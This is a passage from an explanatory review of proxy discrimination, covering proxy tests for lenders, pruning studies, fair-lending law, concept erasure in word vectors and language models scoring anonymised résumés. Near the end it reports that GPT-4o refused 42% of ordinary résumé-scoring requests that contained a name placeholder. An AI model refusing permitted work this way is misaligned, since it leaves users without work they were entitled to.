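With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population. The table compares this rule with a simpler one that flags every variable whose highest share reaches 95%, regardless of group size.

| Group's share of population | Threshold T when B = 19 | Evidence B that a fixed 95% threshold requires |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.7% | 4.75 |
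| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 20% | 82.6% | 76 |
| 3% | 37% | 614 |

The fixed threshold would almost never flag a proxy for a small minority. To reach it, a range would have to be 614 times more common among members of a 3% group than among other people.

Sharma compared the test with five standard measures, including correlation and AUC, on synthetic data. In one variable, members of the group were concentrated in a single range of values. Even when they made up 91% of the people in that range, the variable's correlation with group membership was only 0.02 and its AUC was 0.52, barely above chance. A correlation check would have put this variable on the green list. The test also flagged "husband" and "wife" in the Adult data.

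The test is less reliable when lenders have to estimate race. Estimates make the group's share of each range look closer to its share of the population, so a range in which 95% of people belong to the group might appear to have only 86%. Sharma shows how to lower the threshold to allow for this, but the correction fails if the variable being tested was also used to estimate race. A lender that estimates race from addresses therefore can't use the corrected test on ZIP codes.

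The result also depends on B. Sharma used 19 only as an illustration and leaves the choice to the lender. One suggestion is to calculate B for variables that the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, as a guide. This would make a lender's decisions more consistent, but it uses current practice as the standard, and a lender could raise B until every variable it wanted to keep passed. Even B = 19 is lenient, because if a group makes up 3% of the population, a variable still passes when one of its values raises the chance of membership to 36%.

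### Adjusting a variable instead of deleting it

A flagged variable may still be valuable for predicting default. Sharma's feature adjuster is meant to keep most of that value. It leaves the variable in the data but adds a correction to each borrower's value:

adjusted value = original value + g(other variables)

Here g is a small neural network or a set of decision trees, trained to minimize the sum of two terms. The first is the square of the highest group share in any range of the adjusted variable, with the share smoothed because training needs a quantity that changes gradually. The second is the average squared correction, multiplied by a weight. A low weight allows larger corrections, which hide group membership better but destroy more useful information. The adjuster needs data on group membership during training but not when it processes a new applicant.

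On invented data in which the group made up 20% of people, the test flagged three versions of a variable, with highest shares of 83% to 95%. After adjustment, those shares fell to between 24% and 45%, and all three versions passed. When the variable was a strong predictor, adjusting it instead of deleting it avoided 68% to 90% of the loss in AUC.

Sharma also tried the adjuster on California census data, in a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The test flagged education as a proxy for "some other race", a census category that made up 11.7% of the sample, because at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to it. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC by 0.010. One version of the adjuster avoided about three quarters of that loss and cut the highest share from 29% to 16%. But this trial used B = 3, which set the threshold at 28%. With B = 19, the threshold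 would have been 72% and the test would not have flagged education.

The adjuster calculates the correction from other variables that the lending model also receives, so a flexible enough model could learn the correction and subtract it. The adjusted variable reveals less about the group on its own, but the full set of variables contains exactly as much information about the group as before. Sharma measured the group shares and the AUC but did not report whether the adjustment narrowed the gap in decisions.

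### Why combinations escape

Sharma acknowledges that a set of variables can reveal a protected attribute even if each one passes Sharma's test. If two variables are unrelated within each group, the strengths of their evidence multiply. Suppose a group makes up 20% of borrowers, and two such variables each have a value that is five times more common in the group than outside it. A borrower with one of these values has a 56% chance of belonging to the group, which is below the 82.6% threshold. A borrower with both has an 86% chance, because the combined strength is 25. A third value of the same kind would raise the chance to 97%.

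Sometimes a combination of characteristics completely identifies a group. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI*, found that the German credit dataset contains no single women who wanted a car loan, so the applicants who were single and wanted one were all men. If a model approved people partly for having both characteristics, that rule could benefit only men.

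Testing every combination of variables is impractical. A lender with 300 variables would have 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million sets of three to check, and many would look like proxies by chance. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests judging a model's total proxy power instead. If two models predict repayment equally well, the lender should use the one whose variables are weaker proxies overall. The choice is harder, according to the article, when the more accurate model also has the stronger proxies. For such cases, Sharma proposes also testing the model's decisions for disparate impact.

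### What happens after pruning

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness Setting*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) tested the usual remedy on the Adult data. They compared models trained without gender or marital status with models trained after also deleting age, race and every variable whose correlation with a protected attribute was above 0.35. The second set of models used only the six remaining variables, including occupation, years of education and weekly working hours.

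A second model could still predict gender from those six variables with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80, down from 0.94. The table shows how pruning affected seven ordinary models. The gap is the difference between men's and women's true positive rates.

| Model | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81.0% | 73.7% | 5.5 points | 7.0 |
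| Decision tree | 81.6% | 80.2% | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Support-vector machine | 85.4% | 80.6% | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| LightGBM | 86.6% | 83.7% | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| XGBoost | 87.0% | 83.8% | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Random forest | 85.3% | 82.7% | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| Neural network | 84.9% | 81.6% | 5.3 | 1.7 |

Pruning made every model less accurate and did not reliably narrow the gap, which shrank in four models and grew in three. These changes are weak evidence either way, because the test data contained only about 170 women with high incomes, and differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

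Cornacchia and colleagues also looked for hidden bias by taking people whom a model had rejected and changing their details until it accepted them. They then used the second model to classify each altered profile as a man's or a woman's. Before pruning, women's profiles switched to "male" far more often than men's switched to "female". Women still had to look more like men to be accepted after pruning, which reduced the difference between the two rates from 67 to 40 points with logistic regression but increased it from 71 to 92 with the neural network.

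Gillis found a similar pattern in a simulation of mortgage lending. A model trained on 2,000 Boston applications, with more than 40 variables each, predicted the risk of default for 2,000 others. With race left out, the model still gave minority applicants a higher median risk than white applicants. Deleting the ten variables most correlated with race narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the narrowing came from having fewer variables, which made the predictions for all borrowers more alike. In the same data, Gillis could predict whether a borrower was older than the local median with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status with an AUC of 0.90.

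The Boston data did not record defaults, so Gillis simulated them from the lenders' past rejections and scaled them to match published default rates. If the lenders had rejected minority applicants unfairly, the simulated defaults would contain the same label bias. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the data still contain information about race after pruning, but not of how large the gap would be at a real lender.

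Restricting a model's variables can even widen a gap, as deleting gender did in Reid and O'Callaghan's simulated hiring data. Gillis and Spiess had found that this could happen in an earlier simulation with mortgage data. *The Input Fallacy* gives a lending example. If colleges discriminate against minority applicants, a minority borrower without a degree may be more able, on average, than a white borrower without one, and a model that doesn't use race will overestimate the minority borrower's risk.

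Gillis also worries that a short list of approved variables would exclude some people. In 2010, 11% of US adults had no credit record, and another 8.3% had a record that a standard credit score could not use. Rent and utility payments might show that some of these people are reliable, but a cautious reviewer could delete those variables because they are unfamiliar.

Removing every proxy would still leave another source of inequality. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, compared traditional and machine-learning models on US mortgage data and separated two ways a better model can affect racial groups differently. In "triangulation", the model infers race from other variables. In "flexibility", it fits the relationship between legitimate variables and default more closely. For example, if risk rises steeply at very low incomes, lenders will charge the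 poorest borrowers more when their model fits a curve instead of a straight line. This hurts whichever group has more very poor borrowers, even if the model can't infer race. The paper found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning. Most of the increase in interest-rate disparities came from flexibility, whereas removing proxies targets triangulation.

Leaving out race does not always hurt minority borrowers. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men earned less than loans to women. The company could have corrected its risk estimates by giving the model race and gender, but that would have been illegal. The correction would presumably have raised prices for Black borrowers and men and lowered them for women.

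### Searching for a fairer model

When a model has a disparate impact, most of the lenders Black and colleagues interviewed look for an alternative by drop-one analysis. They remove one variable, retrain the model, measure its disparity and accuracy, then repeat with the next variable. A model with 300 variables gives them 300 alternatives, but most will be very similar to the original because other variables supply the information lost with the missing one.

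A few lenders search much more widely, training thousands of models with different designs and choosing the one with the smallest gap among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. This takes advantage of model multiplicity. If the candidates include the pruned models, the search will find an alternative at least as fair as pruning would. The lender should still confirm the result on new data, because the chosen model's small gap may be partly due to chance. The closest direct comparison is from hiring, where Rottman and colleagues reduced a racial gap to the same size by two methods. An automatic penalty on the gap reduced validity much less than deleting predictors did.

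Lenders hesitate to use such a penalty because it would use data on race in training. Interviewees said regulators had not fully approved such methods. Many lenders also keep model builders away from all demographic data. A separate team tests for bias, and the builders may not see its results. One engineer described being told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Another lender lets its builders use an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because with enough runs they could indirectly learn about borrowers' race.

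A lender that finds a fairer model doesn't have to adopt it. Black and colleagues report that business executives usually make this decision, and that many tolerate almost no loss of performance. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Another pointed out that the same companies may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% to 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

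Upstart's lending model led to such a dispute. After critics argued that its use of education data could penalize graduates of historically Black colleges, the company agreed in 2020 to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) cites all four reports the firm wrote as independent monitor. According to the final report, published in 2024, the monitor and Upstart could not agree on whether a model with smaller racial disparities was accurate enough to count as a viable alternative. The third step of the legal test depends on this question, and the law sets no numerical threshold for answering it.

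### The law at the end of 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rules against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make this enforcement a low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises many lenders, then removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rules for applying ECOA. Black and colleagues note that this changes the agency's position but not ECOA itself, which courts have consistently read as covering disparate impact. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

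On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB in federal court over its changes to Regulation B. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, writes that the changes eliminated or narrowed three protections. Rouzer's organization, the National Consumer Law Center, represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the case as the second against the new rules.

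Disparate treatment remains illegal, and federal officials have paid more attention to proxies. In guidance issued in July 2025, the Justice Department warned organizations with federal funding against "unlawful proxies", meaning neutral criteria that they use as substitutes for race or sex. Its examples include asking job applicants about "lived experience" and recruiting in particular places because of their racial make-up. The guidance is mainly about diversity programs and focuses on why an organization chose a criterion. It offers no statistical test, so a lender can't use it to determine how much information about race a variable may contain.

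States can still act. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending, including its use of automated models. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college as a variable. That rate is obviously related to lending risk, so a reviewer relying on intuition could easily approve it. The settlement required Earnest to test its models in future.

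The federal changes could still greatly change what lenders do. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that they feared regulators' examinations more than lawsuits, and that without legal pressure their companies would not do this work. One lawyer added that testing without a legal duty could create legal risk. Lenders may therefore keep deleting proxies to avoid claims of disparate treatment, but run fewer of the outcome tests that could show whether the deletions work.

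## Word vectors: erasing gender from what a model has learned

Lenders can search for proxies because their data come in named columns. Language models turn each word or document into a long list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding, and usually no single number stands for gender. To remove gender, a developer has to change the vectors, a form of concept erasure.

Programs learn word vectors from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a widely used set that the program word2vec had learned from Google News articles. It represents each of 3 million words and phrases as a list of 300 numbers. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, and the differences between vectors capture relationships. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result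 as subtracting "queen" from "king", so arithmetic can complete "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

Such associations could affect decisions. A search engine that used these vectors to rank computer science students' web pages could put John's page above Mary's, even if the pages were identical except for the names, because the vectors place male names closer to computing terms.

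### Subtracting the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues removed gender in four steps:

1. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and calculated the difference between the vectors in each pair. The differences pointed in roughly similar directions, and a standard statistical method extracted the main one, g, with a length of 1.
2. They listed words that have a gender by definition, such as "brother" and "queen". They began with 218 words from dictionary definitions and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. They treated all other words as neutral.
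3. They subtracted from each neutral word its projection on g, which is the part of its vector that lies along the gender direction, and rescaled the result to a length of 1.
4. They equalized pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that the two words differed only along g and lay equally far to either side of neutral.

In symbols, the third step replaces a neutral word's vector w with

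w − (w · g)g

before rescaling. The product w · g multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The same product measures how similar two words are.

In an invented example with two numbers per word, let the gender direction g be (1, 0), "nurse" (0.6, 0.8), "she" (0.8, 0.6) and "he" (−0.6, 0.8). "Nurse" has a similarity of 0.96 to "she" and 0.28 to "he". Subtracting its projection onto g turns "nurse" into (0, 0.8), and rescaling makes it (0, 1). Its similarity is now 0.6 to "she" and 0.8 to "he". These still differ because the pronouns have different second numbers. Equalizing gives both pronouns the average of their second numbers, 0.7, and sets their first numbers to 0.714 for "she" and −0.714 for "he" to keep their length at 1. "Nurse" then has a similarity of 0.7 to both.

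Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" from word vectors and asked US crowd workers to judge them. Removing gender from the vectors reduced the share that most workers considered stereotyped from 19% to 6%. For example, the vectors now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". They did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

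Bolukbasi and colleagues were less certain about associations between neutral words. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because both "receptionist" and "softball" had female associations. After the treatment, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to "softball", but "bookkeeper" still was. They could not measure the overall improvement because nobody knows how similar such words would be without gender bias.

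### Words that still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the information about gender remained after treatment. They labelled each word male or female by its position along the gender direction in the original vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They ran two tests on the vectors before and after treatment. In the first, an algorithm sorted the 1,000 most strongly gendered words into two clusters without receiving the labels. In the second, a classifier learned from 1,000 words and predicted the labels of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

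Gonen and Goldberg also tested GN-GloVe, a set of word vectors whose developers had concentrated gender information in one number in each vector during training so that users could drop it.

| Vectors | Test | Accuracy without treatment | Accuracy with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% |
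| GN-GloVe | Clustering | 100% | 85.6% |
| GN-GloVe | Classifier | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Removing the gender direction hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Because of this redundant encoding, removing the direction has much the same weakness as deleting the column for sex.

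The tests used the most strongly gendered words, such as "petite" and "burly", so the accuracies would probably be lower for a typical word. Some of the remaining similarity is also legitimate, since "mathematician" and "geometry" would be close even without their shared male associations. Gonen and Goldberg did not test any decisions, but they warned that a résumé classifier could learn to prefer some male-associated words and extend the preference to others. In Parasurama and Sedoc's résumé experiment, removing a gender direction barely reduced the leakage, which supports Gonen and Goldberg's main point.

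### Blocking every linear classifier

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presents iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a linear classifier to predict gender from word vectors, removes from every vector the direction the classifier used, and trains another classifier on what remains. It repeats these steps until a new classifier predicts gender no better than chance.

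On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds of removal reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as "she" minus "he", left it at 80.7%. This suggests that people are poor at guessing where the information is. But a small neural network, which is not limited to linear rules, could still identify gender 85% of the time after all 35 rounds.

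Ravfogel and colleagues also applied INLP to De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies, using vectors from the language model BERT. For each occupation, they measured the gap between men's and women's true positive rates. The root mean square of these gaps fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy in predicting occupations fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. When they represented each biography by the sum of its word vectors instead, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell to 0.425. De-Arteaga and colleagues had lowered it only to 0.71 by removing names and pronouns, which INLP left in the text.

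Each round of INLP also removes a dimension that may contain other information, and Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers for the BERT vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, based on the difference between the groups' average vectors, could protect against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP while disturbing the other relationships between words less.

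*LEACE* (2023) proved that the averages are all that matters for linear classifiers. Let X be a person's or word's vector and Z its group. A linear classifier can learn nothing about the group if and only if

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every group i

In words, each group's average vector must equal the average vector of the whole dataset. This is equivalent to Cov(X, Z) = 0, which means that no number in the vector is linearly correlated with the group.

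A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results, so a group's average score is the score of its average vector. If the groups have equal average vectors, they have the same average score whatever the weights are. Individual scores may still vary around that average, but under the usual training objectives, which are convex, this variation can't reduce the expected loss. A linear classifier trained to predict the group therefore can't do better than giving everyone the same score.

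Many changes would meet this condition, including setting every vector to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change on average, measured by squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P picks out the directions that are correlated with the group after rescaling. Two groups give only one such direction, so LEACE then leaves almost all the other information in place.

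A non-linear classifier can still detect gender when the average vectors for men and women are equal. Suppose a vector has only one number, which is 0 for every woman, −1 for half of the men and 1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, but a classifier can tell them apart by checking whether the number is 0. A single cut-off at 0.5 would also be right 75% of the time if the groups were equally large, because the theorem covers the loss that training minimizes, not the accuracy of every possible cut-off. The guarantee also applies only to the data used to calculate the averages, and new data may differ.

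### What happens after retraining

*LEACE* includes a test on the biographies that is directly relevant to cleaning data and retraining. Erasing gender from BERT's vectors reduced the combined gap in true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the occupation classifier to the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. This reversed almost two thirds of the reduction in the gap, even though no linear classifier could have learned gender from those vectors across the dataset as a whole.

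Equal averages across the whole dataset don't guarantee equal true positive rates, which compare men and women in the same occupation. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the two goals conflict whenever the attribute is associated with the task. Suppose 20% of the men in a dataset are surgeons but only 10% of the women. If a linear score averages 1 for surgeons of either sex and 0 for everyone else, men average 0.2 and women 0.1. LEACE forces these averages to be equal, so the score must either stop distinguishing surgeons from other people or differ between men and women in the same occupation. This conflict may explain part of the gap that remained in the biographies, though neither paper tested that.

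He and colleagues found the predicted leakage in practice. They applied LEACE to the vectors that four image models produced for photographs of celebrities. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive. With all four models, a classifier could still detect the sensitive attribute among people with the same task label.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the groups' averages separately within each task label. In a test on hospital images, it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE, without leaking much more group information within the labels. However, it is designed to leave the overall association between group and label in place, so anyone who could identify a surgeon from a vector could still infer that the person was more likely to be a man. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea for the biographies,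 training each INLP classifier on people from a single occupation.

### Training against an adversary

A developer can also try to keep the attribute out of the vectors while training a model. In adversarial training, one part of a neural network, the encoder, turns a text into a vector, and another part uses the vector to perform the task. A third part, the adversary, is trained to predict the attribute from the same vector. Training adjusts the encoder to improve performance on the task and to make the adversary's predictions less accurate.

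Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. The models predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the writer's race, gender or age was unrelated to the correct answer. The race labels were estimates based on each writer's location and language.

Elazar and Goldberg found that their encoder's output still contained information about the attribute even after the adversary's accuracy had dropped to about 50%. They froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary, and the new classifier was more accurate every time.

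| Task | Attribute | New classifier's accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For the first task, the new classifier was even more accurate, at 59.7%, on tweets the encoder had not seen in training. Using five adversaries at once reduced the original 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn its task. Rare words may be part of the problem, since an encoder has few chances to adjust to them.

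An adversary's failure to predict the attribute during training is therefore not evidence that the attribute is gone, and a developer needs to train a new classifier to check. However, the remaining leakage was often small, and adversarial training can still narrow outcome gaps, as it did in Shen and colleagues' comparison.

Researchers have since tried to make non-linear erasure more reliable. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adapted INLP to use neural networks instead of linear classifiers. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti remove an attribute gradually and track how much useful information is lost. Their method preserved more of this information when the vectors came from more capable models, which keep different concepts more separate.

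*LEACE* conjectured that blocking every non-linear classifier would destroy useful information unless one knew in detail how the data arose. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) offers a guarantee under narrower conditions. It uses a conditional autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector into a code and reconstructs the vector from the code and the attribute. Because the network receives the attribute separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is statistically independent of the attribute, no classifier can recover the attribute from the code. A trained network usually only approximates these conditions, so users still have to test for leakage.

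### Balancing the training images

Some developers leave the vectors unchanged and instead balance the training data, so that each label appears equally often with men and women. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested this on COCO, a collection of photographs labeled by object, and imSitu, a collection labeled by activity. Models can exaggerate the patterns in such data. In imSitu, women appeared cooking twice as often as men, but trained models predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

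To measure this amplification, Wang and colleagues trained two classifiers to guess a person's gender, one from the correct labels and the other from a model's predictions. They added random errors to the correct labels to make them as inaccurate as the predictions. The amplification is the difference between the two classifiers' accuracies.

| Dataset | Training images | Gender guessed from correct labels, no errors added | Gender guessed from predictions | Amplification |
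|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels but did not reduce the amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on unlabelled things in the pictures. For instance, children may often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men. A model that treats children as a sign of cooking will predict cooking too often for women, even if the dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking.

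Balancing did make the predictions for COCO reveal less about gender, but it meant discarding almost three quarters of the COCO images, and the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 53.8 to 42.9. Adversarial training on the original images worked much better. It reduced the amplification to 4.6 points on COCO and 6.6 on imSitu, and lowered F1 by only 1.2 and 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues measured the amplification with newly trained classifiers, as Elazar and Goldberg recommend. Combining the adversary with balanced data reduced the amplification further, to 2.5 and 4.6 points, but also lowered accuracy, as balancing alone had.

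### Repairing the columns of a table

In ordinary tables, a developer can change a column's values until they reveal nothing about the group. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed a method now known as the disparate impact remover. It keeps each person's rank within their own group but gives every group the same distribution of values. The rule for a value y belonging to someone in group x is

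new value = F_A⁻¹(F_x(y))

F_x(y) is the person's quantile, or the share of their group with a value of y or less. F_A⁻¹ converts that quantile into a new value, the median of the values that the different groups have at the same quantile. If there are two groups, this is the midpoint between their two values.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the rule with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 was two standard deviations above the male average, so his new score is 625. A woman who scored 500 was half a standard deviation below the female average, so her new score is 437.5. She would have needed 750 originally to end up with 625.

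To apply the rule, an employer must know each new applicant's sex and use it to change their score. This would invite a claim of disparate treatment in the United States. Sharma's feature adjuster for lenders avoids this problem.

Developers can also repair a column partially by moving each value part of the way to its new position. This usually preserves more accuracy but leaves more of the difference between groups. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the shares of good and bad outcomes that a model predicted correctly. A full repair for gender in the Adult data lowered accuracy only from about 74% to 72%. A full repair for age in the German credit data lowered it from about 72% to 50%, the score expected from guessing.

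The method works only on values that have an order, so Feldman and colleagues dropped columns such as "relationship", the strong proxy for sex in the Adult data. It also repairs each column separately, so combinations of columns can still reveal the group. Suppose each man gets the same score on both of two tests, while women who do well on one do equally badly on the other. Each test could have the same distribution of scores for men and women, so the repair would change nothing, but a model that compared the two scores could identify almost everyone's sex.

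## Language models reading anonymised résumés

Some employers now ask a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, to score résumés. The employer cannot see or clean the text the developer trained the model on, but can delete identifying details from each résumé or instruct the model to ignore them. Anyone with access to the numbers the model computes as it reads a résumé can also edit those numbers.

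### Languages and hobbies in Singapore

Anonymisation usually removes names and contact details but leaves most of the résumé unchanged. Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested how much the rest reveals in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026). They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore, leaving out any that required a particular language or ethnicity, and had a language model write one nameless résumé for each job. They then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. For each of four groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian), five versions suggested a man and five a woman. One version for Malay men, for example, listed Malay, the martial art silat, crowd control at a mosque and gym workouts. Work history, education and skills were the same in all 40 versions.

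Language models could easily tell the groups apart. Tan and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. The models scored 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender, where 1 is a perfect score. The researchers then removed the added information from the résumés one category at a time. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

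| Added information left in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity. However, Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so the fall to 0.130 doesn't show that deleting only the languages would hide ethnicity. Volunteering at a mosque or belonging to a Tamil society would probably still reveal it. Several weaker clues together revealed gender.

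Tan and colleagues then gave 18 models two hiring tasks. In the first, a model chose between a résumé with the added section and the neutral original, or declared a tie. In the second, it scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how many jobs each group had a top-scoring résumé for. The gap between the best and worst of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the first task and 6.3 in the second.

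Chinese men ranked first most often, and Malay and Indian applicants tended to rank lowest. Counting ties as half a win, résumés with Chinese markers beat the neutral original about 63% of the time, compared with 60% for Caucasian, 59% for Malay and 58% for Indian markers, so every group gained from the added section. In the scoring task, men also ranked above women within all four ethnic groups. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably narrow the gaps.

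Tan and colleagues deliberately based the markers on stereotypes. They say their results measure how vulnerable models are to obvious cues, not how much discrimination happens in real hiring. Many real résumés would contain weaker cues.

The markers also differ in ways an employer might care about. In the published lists, seven of the ten Chinese versions mention a leadership position, such as team captain or club president, compared with three of the Caucasian versions, one of the Indian and none of the Malay. A model that rewarded leadership would rank the groups in much the same order.

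A smaller test avoids this problem. Tan and colleagues added only a line listing languages to the résumés for 98 of the jobs and repeated the first task with four models. The Chinese version still won most often with every model. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 points with Mistral Small to 13.3 with GPT-5 mini. This is the study's best evidence that ethnic cues affect decisions, but it isn't conclusive, because about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese and Mandarin could be useful even in jobs that don't require it.

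### German résumés written by language models

A language model that helps write a résumé can add clues to the applicant's gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, keeping the profile's qualifications the same. The names were split equally between men and women and between German and Turkish. They then asked several language models to write a German résumé for each pair.

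The researchers then deleted the names and personal details and merged gendered job titles, for instance by changing "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater". Finally, they trained a simple classifier to predict the gender and ethnicity of the original name from the remaining words.

| Model that wrote the résumés | AUC for gender | AUC for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.900 | 0.499 |
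| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.754 | 0.503 |

Much of the leakage came from different words for "specialist". All three models used the neutral word "Fachkraft" more often for women. For men, GPT-4o mini tended to use "Fachmann", and Gemini tended to use "Profi", short for "professional". The cleaning merged "Fachmann" with its female form, "Fachfrau", but left "Fachkraft" as a separate word, so the choice between them still revealed gender.

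On average, the classifier used only 5 to 11 words, depending on the model. Merging a few more synonyms might therefore have removed much of the leakage, though Leininger and colleagues didn't test this. They suggest that applicants leave their names out when they ask a language model for help, so that the name can't influence the text.

The low figures for ethnicity don't show that anonymisation would hide it in real résumés. The profiles contained no information about ethnicity, so ethnicity could enter only through the model's reaction to a name. GPT-4o mini occasionally listed Turkish as the mother tongue of people with Turkish names, but too rarely to help the classifier. Real applicants would list the languages they speak, and in Singapore these were enough to reveal ethnicity. Leininger and colleagues also didn't test whether the leaked information affected hiring decisions.

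### Removing the name in Japan

Anonymisation looks far more successful in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* by Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026). They had a language model convert 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, then made versions of each with 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored every version from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

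Telling the models to disregard name and gender still left a gap of 0.14 points, and the change was small enough to be due to chance. Replacing the name with a placeholder reduced the gap from 0.139 points to 0.004 in four of the five models. Hoffstedde and colleagues left the fifth, GPT-4o, out of this comparison because it refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder.

The placeholder worked in this experiment because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions, so deleting it made them identical. In Singapore, the cues were in parts of the résumé that anonymisation leaves in place, and in Germany the name had influenced the rest of the text before anyone deleted it. The three results are therefore compatible. Deleting a name removes the bias that comes directly from it, but a real résumé can also contain the other kinds of cue.

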